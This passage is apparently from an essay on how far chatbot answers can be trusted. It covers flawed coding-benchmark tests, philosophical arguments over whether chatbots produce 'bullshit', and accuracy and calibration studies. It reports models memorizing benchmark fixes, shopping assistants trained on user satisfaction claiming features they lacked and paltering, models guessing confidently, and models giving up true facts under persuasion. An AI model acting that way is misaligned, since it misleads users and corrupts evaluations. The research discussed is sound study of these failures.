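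The tests can also be wrong. AI developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects, to compare models. A model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before programmers fixed it, and writes a change without seeing the tests. The change passes if the tests for the repair succeed and everything that worked before still works.

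OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One set of tests covered three separate bugs, but the description covered only one.

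The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, and those are more likely to have faulty tests. But the 82 problems with faulty tests are 16% of the full 500. A programmer who solved every problem as described, without guessing what the faulty tests required, might score only 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so faulty tests may have caused many of their remaining failures.

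Some of their successes were doubtful too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them contained a detail it had memorized from the software's later release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the original repairs from memory. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research organization Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

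OpenAI had built this set in 2024 to remove faulty problems, and three engineers had independently reviewed each one, but they missed the flaws. The later audit examined problems that a model often failed, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct code but poorly suited to finding tests that accept broken code, which are more dangerous to anyone who later uses the code.

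## The charge that chatbots produce bullshit

Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* is about people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth, because she wants to lead someone away from it. But a student who hasn't read a novel can praise its "sense of loss" without knowing or caring whether it has one. Her remark may well be true, since many novels do, and Frankfurt says that bullshit need not be false. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he adds that a bullshitter may not want to deceive us about the facts or about his own beliefs, but necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". The student appears to be describing a novel when she is trying to impress her teacher.

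Not all of Frankfurt's examples of bullshit involve a hidden purpose. Fania Pascal, a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein, told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She was almost certainly not trying to mislead him about how much she knew about dogs' feelings. The dispute over chatbots depends partly on whether bullshit requires a hidden purpose or only indifference to truth.

### The argument from indifference

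Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what she is up to, and "soft" if she doesn't. Their case that chatbots produce at least the soft kind runs roughly as follows:

1. A chatbot either has intentions or has none.
2. If it has none, it doesn't intend to say what is true.
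3. If it has some, they match its design, which is to produce text like a person's, so it still doesn't intend to say what is true.
4. A source that doesn't intend to say what is true is indifferent to the truth of its text.
5. Text produced with indifference to its truth is bullshit.

It follows that everything a chatbot produces is bullshit, including the true sentences. The three philosophers accept this conclusion and repeat it in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, where they object to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations". When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his usually accurate eyesight has gone wrong. When a chatbot invents a court case, nothing has gone wrong in this way, because it produces invented cases the same way it produces real ones. They also worry that the word "hallucination" treats the program as a person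 and draws blame away from its makers and users.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Stella, the creationist teacher, doesn't intend to tell her class what she believes is true, but she follows the evidence closely and would be upset to find a mistake in her notes. A stone doesn't intend to say what is true either, and nobody would accuse it of bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater see this difficulty and answer that a chatbot, unlike a stone, produces text that looks like statements of fact, and that people have designed it to be convincing. The third step depends on what developers reward in training, which has changed since the early chatbots.

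The argument for hard bullshit needs more assumptions. It assumes that a program's function counts as an intention and that ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker. ChatGPT would then intend to pass for something with its own beliefs and purposes. Hicks and his colleagues admit that this relies on controversial views about the mind. The argument also fits poorly with a chatbot that identifies itself as an AI program. They suggest that the bullshitter may instead be the person using the program, such as a student who hands in a generated essay.

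They also concede that likely sentences are often true, so a chatbot, like a good human bullshitter, can be more accurate than chance while remaining indifferent to truth.

### From indifference to unreliability

Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* reports that Hicks hopes the term "bullshit" might dissuade students from using chatbots. Part of his reason is that students outsource thinking they could do better themselves, which is a good reason however accurate the chatbot is. But the charge of bullshit gives students a reason to distrust a chatbot's factual answers only if we also assume that a source indifferent to truth is not accurate enough to rely on.

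Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, comes close to defending a strong version of this premise. He imagines a friend who likes people to think he is an insomniac and always understates how long he slept. If the friend lies and says he slept three hours, Landes can infer that he slept longer. But if the friend has no idea how long he slept and says "three hours" because it sounds low, he is bullshitting. Landes thinks that nothing then follows about how long the friend slept, because bullshit, unlike a lie, has no connection to the truth that a listener can work back from.

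This is correct if the friend picks his number the same way however long he slept, but he might not. Suppose he never knows how long he slept, and says "three hours" whenever he feels sorry for himself, which happens on 60% of mornings after a short night and 15% of mornings after a longer one. He is still bullshitting, but his remark is four times as likely after a short night as after a longer one. If one night in five is short, hearing him say it raises the probability that last night was short from 20% to 50%. His remark is informative even though he isn't trying to inform anyone, because his mood depends on his sleep.

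The strong premise also conflicts with the concession that chatbots can beat chance. A weaker premise would be that indifferent sources beat chance, but not by enough. Nothing in the argument supports this, because "better than chance" covers a wide range. Someone who names capitals by picking from a list of 195 will be right about 0.5% of the time, so sources that are right 2% and 99% of the time both beat chance. A reader could find out which of these she has by asking it 200 questions about capitals, but not by applying Frankfurt's concept.

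A more modest and plausible premise is that when the answer that sounds right differs from the true one, an honest witness who notices has a reason to choose the true one that a bluffing student lacks. This helps a reader guess where a model that only predicts text will go wrong, as with the popular story about Einstein's mathematics, but not how often.

Landes thinks people can learn from bullshit if its subject is within their "epistemic reach", meaning that they could check it for themselves. In his example, he is bored in front of Monet's *Haystacks* and remarks that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. His companion studies the painting and decides that he is right. When Landes confesses that he was bluffing, she still has reason to believe the remark, because she has seen it for herself. He recommends using chatbots in the same way, for code that people can run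 or moral arguments they can think through. He recalls that advice from GPT-4o settled his own uncertainty about a moral dilemma.

This is sensible advice for someone who doesn't know how accurate the source has been, but a reader who has checked its answers to one kind of question and found them accurate doesn't need to check every later answer of that kind.

### Replies to the charge

Sarah Fisher, replying in 2024, thinks the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right but needs a new definition of bullshitting, because being indifferent may itself be a state of mind and only someone with the right intentions can say anything. Stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" don't greet anyone. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without mentioning minds. A system does it when it answers a factual request without having assessed whether its answer is true.

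On this definition, a chatbot can stop producing bullshit. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced a detailed story about a garden party in the summer of 1992. In November it answered the same request by saying there was no record of such an incident. We can't tell from two replies what had changed, and Fisher uses them only to illustrate the possibility. A system could check a draft against other sources before showing it to the user, look the answer up first, or pass a calculation to a program that does arithmetic. Hicks, Humphries and Slater are less impressed by such additions, pointing out that a chatbot can send the other program the wrong question or misreport its answer.

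Fisher allows that a system has stopped bullshitting even if the sources it consults are bad. A chatbot that checked every claim about vaccines against a conspiracy website would pass her test but constantly mislead its users. A bare next-word predictor answering questions about European capitals would fail the test but nearly always be right. Her test shows whether a system has any procedure for catching errors, which is worth knowing, but users also need to know how well the procedure works.

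Routledge denies that the concept of bullshit applies to chatbots. Frankfurt's concern was moral. He thought that social institutions depend on respect for truth, and that the bullshitter undermines this respect by pursuing some ulterior motive. Routledge argues that speech without such a motive isn't bullshit. An actor rehearsing a script and a singer performing a lyric are indifferent to whether their words are true, but neither is bullshitting. Chatbots have biases, some from their owners, but a biased source need not be indifferent to truth. Routledge prefers words for particular faults, such as "botsplaining" for confident explanations with no basis and "botlicking" for flattery.

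The actor is a good counterexample to the claim that indifference alone makes something bullshit. But he is not much like a chatbot asked for a train time, because his audience knows that his lines aren't reports, while the traveler wants a fact and gets something that looks like one. Whether there is a motive to mislead also depends on how a company deploys the chatbot, since the operator can supply one. *Machine Bullshit* reports an experiment in which AI assistants had instructions to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with interests of its own. Claims without supporting evidence rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and by 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

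Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, also starts from Frankfurt and argues that recent accounts conclude too quickly that language models are bullshitting. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "bullshitting" along with "hallucination" and "confabulation", arguing that none of these mental metaphors helps us better understand a chatbot's factual mistakes.

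Gunkel and Coghlan objected in 2025 that "bullshit" should describe flaws in the text rather than the process that produced it. Wyatt sets out their reasons in *Output first*. Models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading, yet they still sometimes produce text that is false, exaggerated or shallow. A human bullshitter could have cared about the truth, but whether a chatbot could is contentious. And calling everything a chatbot produces bullshit doesn't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Wyatt contrasts a list of five nonexistent philosophy articles from ChatGPT, which deserves the name, with a report from the chatbot Claude that finds real flaws in a draft paper, which doesn't.

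Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. He borrows an example from the philosopher Florian Cova, in which a visitor to a restaurant in Nice orders the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. Whoever wrote the menu meant the name to match the dish, and an experienced diner could have guessed what it was. So a writer's aim at truth doesn't prevent text from being bullshit, and text can be accurate without that aim.

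Wyatt then says that an entity is bullshitting if it is carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. This is close to an ordinary measure of unreliability with the threshold set at one half, and like that measure, it works only if the kind of question is specified. The invented source that was right about 99% of common questions and 30% of questions about obscure people would be bullshitting only about obscure people. Wyatt's account is clear and usable, but nobody can use it to decide in advance whether to rely on a chatbot, because applying it requires checking many answers first.

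### Chatbot answers as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that users treat chatbots somewhat as an audience treats an actor. On widely accepted theories, words have meaning because a speaker intends to communicate, follows conventions that she could have broken, or has the right causal links to the things she is talking about. Mallory thinks that current chatbots meet none of these conditions, so their text is literally meaningless. He thinks that people who read it are playing a game of make-believe in which a character has said something, and that they are not confused.

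Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist by turning patients' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum called this delusional thinking, but Mallory compares her to someone who cries at a play. If she had believed that the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

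In make-believe, it doesn't matter how a prop came about. A banana can be Brutus's dagger whatever it was grown for. The philosopher Kendall Walton imagined cracks in a rock that spell out the beginning of a story about three bears, which a reader could enjoy much as if someone had written it. The origin of the stones does matter to Taylor's passenger, because she wants to know whether she is in Wales.

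Mallory accepts that people also want facts from chatbots, and he explains how make-believe can supply them. If someone says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, a listener who pretends that Italy is a boot learns where a real town is. A pocket calculator doesn't know what numerals mean, but we treat the marks on its screen as an answer, and they reliably match the correct one. People can also treat letters from a Ouija board as answers, but that is a poor way to find out the capital of Burkina Faso, while asking Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is a good one. The pretense is similar in both cases, so the difference must lie in what determines the letters. Mallory says that whether to trust a chatbot depends on factors like its design, its training data and how far outsiders can examine it.

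Fictionalism doesn't change how reliable chatbots are, but it draws attention to a skill that readers of fiction already have. Someone can learn from the Sherlock Holmes stories that Baker Street is near Regent's Park, but not that a detective lived there. To tell the difference, she needs some idea of which details the author took from the real London. A chatbot's user has a similar task, but without the help that readers of fiction get from knowing that characters' names are usually invented.

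A person who asks Siri when a film starts doesn't seem to be pretending anything, which casts some doubt on the theory. Mallory also grants that some users really are mistaken, such as people who argue with a bot online without realizing it is one. If he is right about the rest, a chatbot asserts nothing and so can't bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, although a user who relies on the wrong start time will still miss the film.

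### Measuring indifference

*Machine Bullshit*, from July 2025, tries to measure what the philosophers argue about. Its Bullshit Index compares a model's claims with its "internal belief", which is the probability it assigns to a statement's being true when the researchers put the statement to it as a multiple-choice question. Let *p* be this probability, and let *y* be 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

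1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (mean *p* when *y* = 1 − mean *p* when *y* = 0) / σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *r* is the correlation between belief and claim, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true. An index of 0 means that the claims perfectly follow the beliefs or perfectly reverse them, as they would for a consistent liar. An index of 1 means that claims and beliefs are uncorrelated, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

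The facts don't appear in this formula. Suppose two models make the same claims about four statements each, but about different subjects:

| Claim | Model A's belief | Fact for A | Model B's belief | Fact for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.9 | false | 0.9 | true |
| true | 0.9 | false | 0.1 | true |
| false | 0.1 | true | 0.9 | false |
| false | 0.1 | true | 0.1 | false |

Model A's average belief is 0.9 for the statements it claims are true and 0.1 for the others. The standard deviation is 0.4 and *q* is 0.5, so *r* = 0.8 / 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 and the index is 0. Its claims match its beliefs perfectly, but they are all wrong. Model B's average belief is 0.5 in both groups, so *r* is 0 and the index is 1, the highest indifference it can record, even though every claim is right. Indifference and inaccuracy are therefore different quantities. With only four statements, Model B's result could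 be luck, since random guesses would all be right one time in 16. But Model B could also be copying its answers from a good database regardless of its own estimates, and it would then keep being right.

The index has other odd features. It can't be calculated for a model that claims every statement is true, because there is no second group to compare, yet that model's output might be the purest bullshit of all. A model with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.49 that made the same claims as Model A would also score 0, even though it was nearly guessing. The "internal belief" is also itself an answer to a question rather than a direct measure of what the model has learned.

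In the main experiment, an AI assistant helped a user shop for products. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear. They focused on the cheapest product because the user would be most pleased to find the feature there. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b (released in 2023) and Llama-3-8b (2024), before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified the assistant's claims.

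After the training, the index rose by 0.285. For Llama-3-8b, the share of cases in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature changed as follows:

| What the assistant's information showed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |

These figures also show how far a shopper could rely on what the assistant said. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the product has the feature, and the assistant has the information. Before the training, the assistant was about 7.4 times as likely to say the feature was there when it was as when it wasn't, so she could be 88% sure. Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely, and she could be 59% sure. But if the assistant said the feature was missing, she could be about 95% sure of that both before and after. When a feature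 was missing, the trained assistant said so only 25.8% of the time, down from 61.9%, but it hardly ever said a feature was missing when it was there. A shopper who knew this record could therefore act on the assistant's reports that a feature was missing and ignore its assurances that one was there.

The researchers also looked for four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, and its estimated harm to users' purchasing decisions nearly doubled. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, it rose by only 7.9%. These results are less secure than the ones about product features because they depend on judgments about style. People asked to label such language agreed barely more than chance would predict, scoring 0.03 to 0.18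 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority of people 70% to 90% of the time.

### Whether training rewards truth

DeVilling offers a general explanation for results like these. In training on human feedback, he argues, people reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so "truth carries no gradient". A gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model's weights, so he means that an answer's truth does not itself affect the adjustment. He describes a commercial model that had learned to give the kind of answer people like. In October 2024, it gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM, then apologized and agreed when the user pointed out that it had no access to the current time.

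As stated, the claim is too strong even for human feedback. Imagine that raters compare 100 pairs of equally polished answers, one true and one false in each pair. Truth has no influence on the reward only if they choose the true answer about 50 times. That may well happen with the delivery date of a package, which they can't check, but not with the capital of France. If they choose the true answer 70 times, training will favor true answers. DeVilling's better point is that other qualities can outweigh truth. He cites evidence that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one that hedges. The shopping experiment fits this point, since the assistant's claims were still connected to its information after training, but more weakly. Some of the remaining connection may have been left over from before training.

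The claim is false for training on checked answers, where a wrong number gets no reward, however politely the model gives it. DeVilling limits his argument to human feedback and says he has not tested whether it extends to methods such as process supervision, which rewards correct steps of reasoning. But training on checked answers also undermines the third step of the argument by Hicks, Humphries and Slater. When developers select a model for giving correct answers, producing humanlike text is no longer its only design goal. Hicks, Humphries and Slater claim in Scientific American that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. This no longer describes how developers train such models, although it can still describe how a model produces a particular answer.

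This kind of training works only where answers can be checked. A program can compare a number with the right one, but it can't easily check a biography of a local politician. The checks may also be wrong, as OpenAI found with the faulty tests in its set of programming problems. And scoring models on correct answers can encourage bluffing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. Wyatt quotes a 2025 paper in which Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI attribute models' confident errors to training and evaluation that reward guessing in this way.

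DeVilling's complaint about wording therefore still applies after the change in training. He imagines a model that is 70% confident about each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but it writes every answer as a flat statement, so the user can't tell that 15 or so are likely to be wrong. He proposes dividing the confidence an answer expresses by the evidence that supports it, and training models to keep the ratio near 1, but admits that measuring the evidence remains an open problem. Until someone solves it, a developer could at least reward a model for saying "I'm about 70% sure". Users could then compare that figure with how often such answers turn out to be right.

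## Factual answers from language models

To find out how often a model's answers are right, testers need a sample of questions, an answer key and a grading rule. They usually put each question to the model in a new conversation and mark the reply as right, wrong or declined. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which announced one such test in 2024, explains that questions with one short answer are preferred because a long reply can contain dozens of factual claims, and grading all of them is hard. A model's score on names and dates is therefore only indirect evidence of how accurate it is when it writes a three-page biography.

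Testers can also ask the model how confident it is. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives one of three levels of confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 50% | 300 | 135 | 45% |

If the model were well calibrated, the first and last columns would match. This invented model is overconfident at every level, by an average of 6.5 percentage points. A user who has seen the table can correct for this by reading "70%" as 60%, much as the hiker corrected her compass. But good calibration isn't enough to make stated confidence useful. The model got 655 answers right in all, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "65.5%" to every answer, but that figure wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

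None of these figures depends on whether the model aims at truth. Calibration compares a model's estimates with the facts, whereas the Bullshit Index compares them with the model's claims.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper traces such errors to both pretraining and post-training.

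Pretraining produces errors because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but nothing else in its training text implies a stranger's birthday. The paper makes this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a list in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors. Anyone can use a language model to sort the list, by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must also write errors:

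error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − *V*/*E* − δ.

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ is also usually small after pretraining. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones at all, its sorting error is about one half, so nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

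For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, which appears in many places. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. It also doesn't assume that the model predicts one word after another, which counts against the common idea that word prediction causes such errors.

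OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. For example, a program that answered from a good database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid them. Later training could teach a model to decline, but the usual tests encourage bluffing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

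Suppose a model is 60% confident of an answer, and its confidence is accurate. On a plain test with no penalties, answering earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer. If the test takes off 3 points for each error, answering earns

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

and abstaining is better. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes an answer worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above *t*. A penalty of 3 sets this threshold at 75% (the paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3), and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

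Guessing can have a large effect on a whole test. For example, two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and 4 of the other 40 by guessing. If one declines those 40 questions and the other guesses, the one that guesses gives 4 more right answers but also 36 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Plain score | Score with 3 points off per error | Right when it answers |
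|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Bold | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 | 64% |

A developer who uses the plain test to choose which model to release will release the bold model, whose answers are much less reliable. With the penalty, the cautious model wins easily. So developers can change how reliable their models are by changing what they reward, whether or not the models intend anything.

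The penalty works only if the model's confidence is roughly right. With a threshold of 65%, the overconfident model in the first table would answer the questions it rated at 70%. It would lose points on them, because it gets only 60% of them right.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and colleagues propose that the main tests state the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, and they call such tests "open rubric" evaluations. They doubt that separate tests for hallucination will change much while the tests that decide a model's ranking still reward guessing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines open models and distinguishes abstaining from following the stated rule. For example, a model may decline 30% of the questions whether the confidence threshold is 50% or 90%, which shows that it abstains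 but doesn't adjust to the threshold.

### Results for current models

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge in several economically important fields with AA-Omniscience. The test deducts a point for each wrong answer and none when a model declines to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

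In a late-2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%. If every question counts as right, wrong or declined, it got about 22% wrong and declined about 10%, so it was right about 76% of the time when it answered. Gemini 4 Carbon wasn't among the three most accurate entries, the third of which had 66%, so it got at most 66% right and about 12% wrong. It was therefore right at least 85% of the time when it answered, which made its answers safer to accept than Fable 5.1's, even though it gave fewer right ones.

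Scores have risen quickly. Earlier in 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were current, the best score in the Artificial Analysis ranking was 33. Models from three companies led in the six subject areas, and Artificial Analysis advised choosing a model for the intended use. This is a practical case of the reference-class problem. For the same reason, the 76% figure should not be applied to simple questions, such as what the capital of France is.

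Artificial Analysis's separate "hallucination rate" is easier to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. In an intermediate ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can score this low by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows.

Questions about news are harder than questions about settled facts because the right answer may have changed recently. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure that covers sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion as well as accuracy.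 Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. In one answer, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, a mistake that can be expected from a model that works from old text.

The graders knew the stories well, but they also worked for organizations that compete with AI assistants for readers. They tested free versions from the middle of 2025, which the companies have since replaced, so the study's percentages are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026. The study is still good evidence that an accurate news answer can cite the wrong source.

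### When the answer key is wrong

A grade also depends on whether the answer key is correct. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem requires adapting a known technique to a new case and would take a world expert about a day or less. They supplied values for the quantities and asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess, because the same formula can be written in many equivalent forms. They then tested five AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search and run code.

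GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the open model GLM 5.3 solved 21. Astra still solved 46 without web search, which suggests that it had memorized much of the literature. At first Astra seemed to have missed several more, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Two other problems left a choice of convention open, so the graders had to accept more than one answer.

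Like OpenAI's audit of programming problems, this recheck covered only apparent failures, so it couldn't reveal a mistake that Astra shared with a specialist. Two wrong answers are unlikely to match by chance when the answer is a long decimal, but they could match if both relied on the same faulty published formula.

Errors in the answer key also affect good models more than bad ones. If 10% of the key is wrong, a perfect model loses 10 points, while a model that is right half the time loses about 5, so the test understates the difference between them. Fifty problems is also a small sample. A score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%, and even a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, by the 3/*n* rule.

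### Answers that change under pressure

In most tests, a model is asked each question only once, but users also argue with the answers. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk language models out of five well-established facts: that the Earth is round, that people landed on the Moon, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They told a model that partners need to share beliefs, or that it only repeats patterns from its training data and so can't really know anything. They then used whatever it conceded as a reason to concede more. They offered no specific evidence against any of the five facts. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment about the true one.

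All eight models in the first set, from October 2025, gave way, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026 the researchers tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some resisted the appeals to friendship but gave way after longer arguments about whether they could know anything. In one exchange, DeepSeek Reasoner replied, "Just you and me. The Earth is flat," after a user asked it to take a risk and put its training data aside.

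These results show that such failures happen, but they don't measure how often. Sokol and colleagues held five conversations with each model about each claim, and counted the model as giving way if it did so in any of them. A model that gave way in 10% of conversations would have a 41% chance of failing at least once in five independent ones. They also changed their arguments when a model didn't give way, and they didn't try the same arguments on people.

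Someone who just wants to know the capital of Spain is unlikely to press a chatbot for a wrong answer, but a user who sincerely believes that the Moon landings were fake may do so. An accuracy figure from single questions doesn't measure how reliable the chatbot's answers are under that pressure. Testers could treat pressure as one more condition and report how often answers are right when first given and again after three objections. They would have to include cases in which the objections are correct, because a model that never changed its answer would be unreliable too.

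### Questions with no answer key

Many people ask chatbots for recommendations, which often have no correct answer that anyone can look up. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for choices between two options, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. It records whether the model's choice survives four kinds of test:

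- Tier 0 repeats the question in the same words.
- Tier 1 rewords it without changing the decision, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
- Tier 2 narrows it, for instance to engineering students.
- Tier 3 broadens or shifts it, for instance to high-school students.

A recommendation gets "No Warrant" if the choice changes in tier 0 or tier 1, "Conditional Warrant" if it first changes in tier 2, "Basic Warrant" if it changes only in tier 3, and "Strong Warrant" if it never changes. A change isn't always a fault. If engineers need laptops and other students don't, a good adviser would change her recommendation, and the user can see from the certificate that she should first settle what kind of student she is buying for.

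Vardi and Sedoc ran the certificate on 100 questions and seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's models in the study, got No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got No Warrant on 81.

The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so they checked whether the certificate behaved as a measure of support should. They asked people to classify 24 of the altered questions, and for 23 of them most raters chose the intended tier. For another 40 questions, experts set or reviewed the expected category in advance. The average category rose in the expected order, and the results were statistically significant for five of six models. Individual certificates were less accurate. The best model matched the expected category 60% of the time and the worst 30%, while picking one of the four categories at random would match 25%.

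They also put the original 100 questions to 63 people and got about 21 answers to each. People tended to agree more on questions where the certificate was stronger. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the seven models and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The certificate can show when a model's stated confidence has little basis. Two of the models gave their confidence as 100% when asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one, but both chose the other option when asked the same question again.

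Agreement among people is a poor substitute for truth. When asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, people split by about 64% to 36%, although the answer is coal. A model can also be consistently wrong. One with a fixed prejudice would receive Strong Warrant for it, and Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could pass every test. A failed certificate is therefore a good reason to look further, but a perfect one is rather weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

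### What a producer's aims add

A producer's aims seem to matter most on questions that no tester has tried, which are most of the questions people ask chatbots. Suppose that two sources each get 95% of a test right, but one is trying to find the truth and the other is trying to win the graders' approval. Both aims lead to the same answers on the test because the graders have the key. If someone then asks a question that nobody can check, and the pleasing answer is false, the second source has a reason to give that answer, while the first still has a reason to look for the true one. A user couldn't tell the two sources apart from their test records, which are identical.

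This is the best argument that aims matter to reliability, and some evidence fits it. The shopping assistants in *Machine Bullshit* made many more false claims after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In related work, Sokol and colleagues ask whether models that resist persuasion would also resist arguments their developers never trained them against, and they would count that broader resistance as real persistence, whatever kind of training had produced it.

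But on this argument, a source's aim is only one piece of evidence about its future reliability, alongside its training, design and record, and we don't have to establish it before assessing reliability. Suppose that on the untested questions the truth-seeker would be right 95% of the time and the approval-seeker 60%. A user then finds a way to check 20 of these questions, and the source got 19 right. That result is about 770 times as likely from the truth-seeker as from the approval-seeker. Even if she had been 90% sure that the source was seeking approval, she should now be about 99% sure that it isn't. She has also learned directly that it does well on these questions, which is what she needed to know. The 19 right answers would be evidence of its reliability even if it had some third aim, or none.

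Aiming at truth doesn't guarantee accuracy. Textbook writers, for example, once put the number of human chromosomes at 48 instead of 46. Most of the evidence about a language model's aims, if it has any, comes from its training and behavior, which are also the evidence about its reliability. With a human witness, we often have other evidence, such as her reputation and what she stands to gain.

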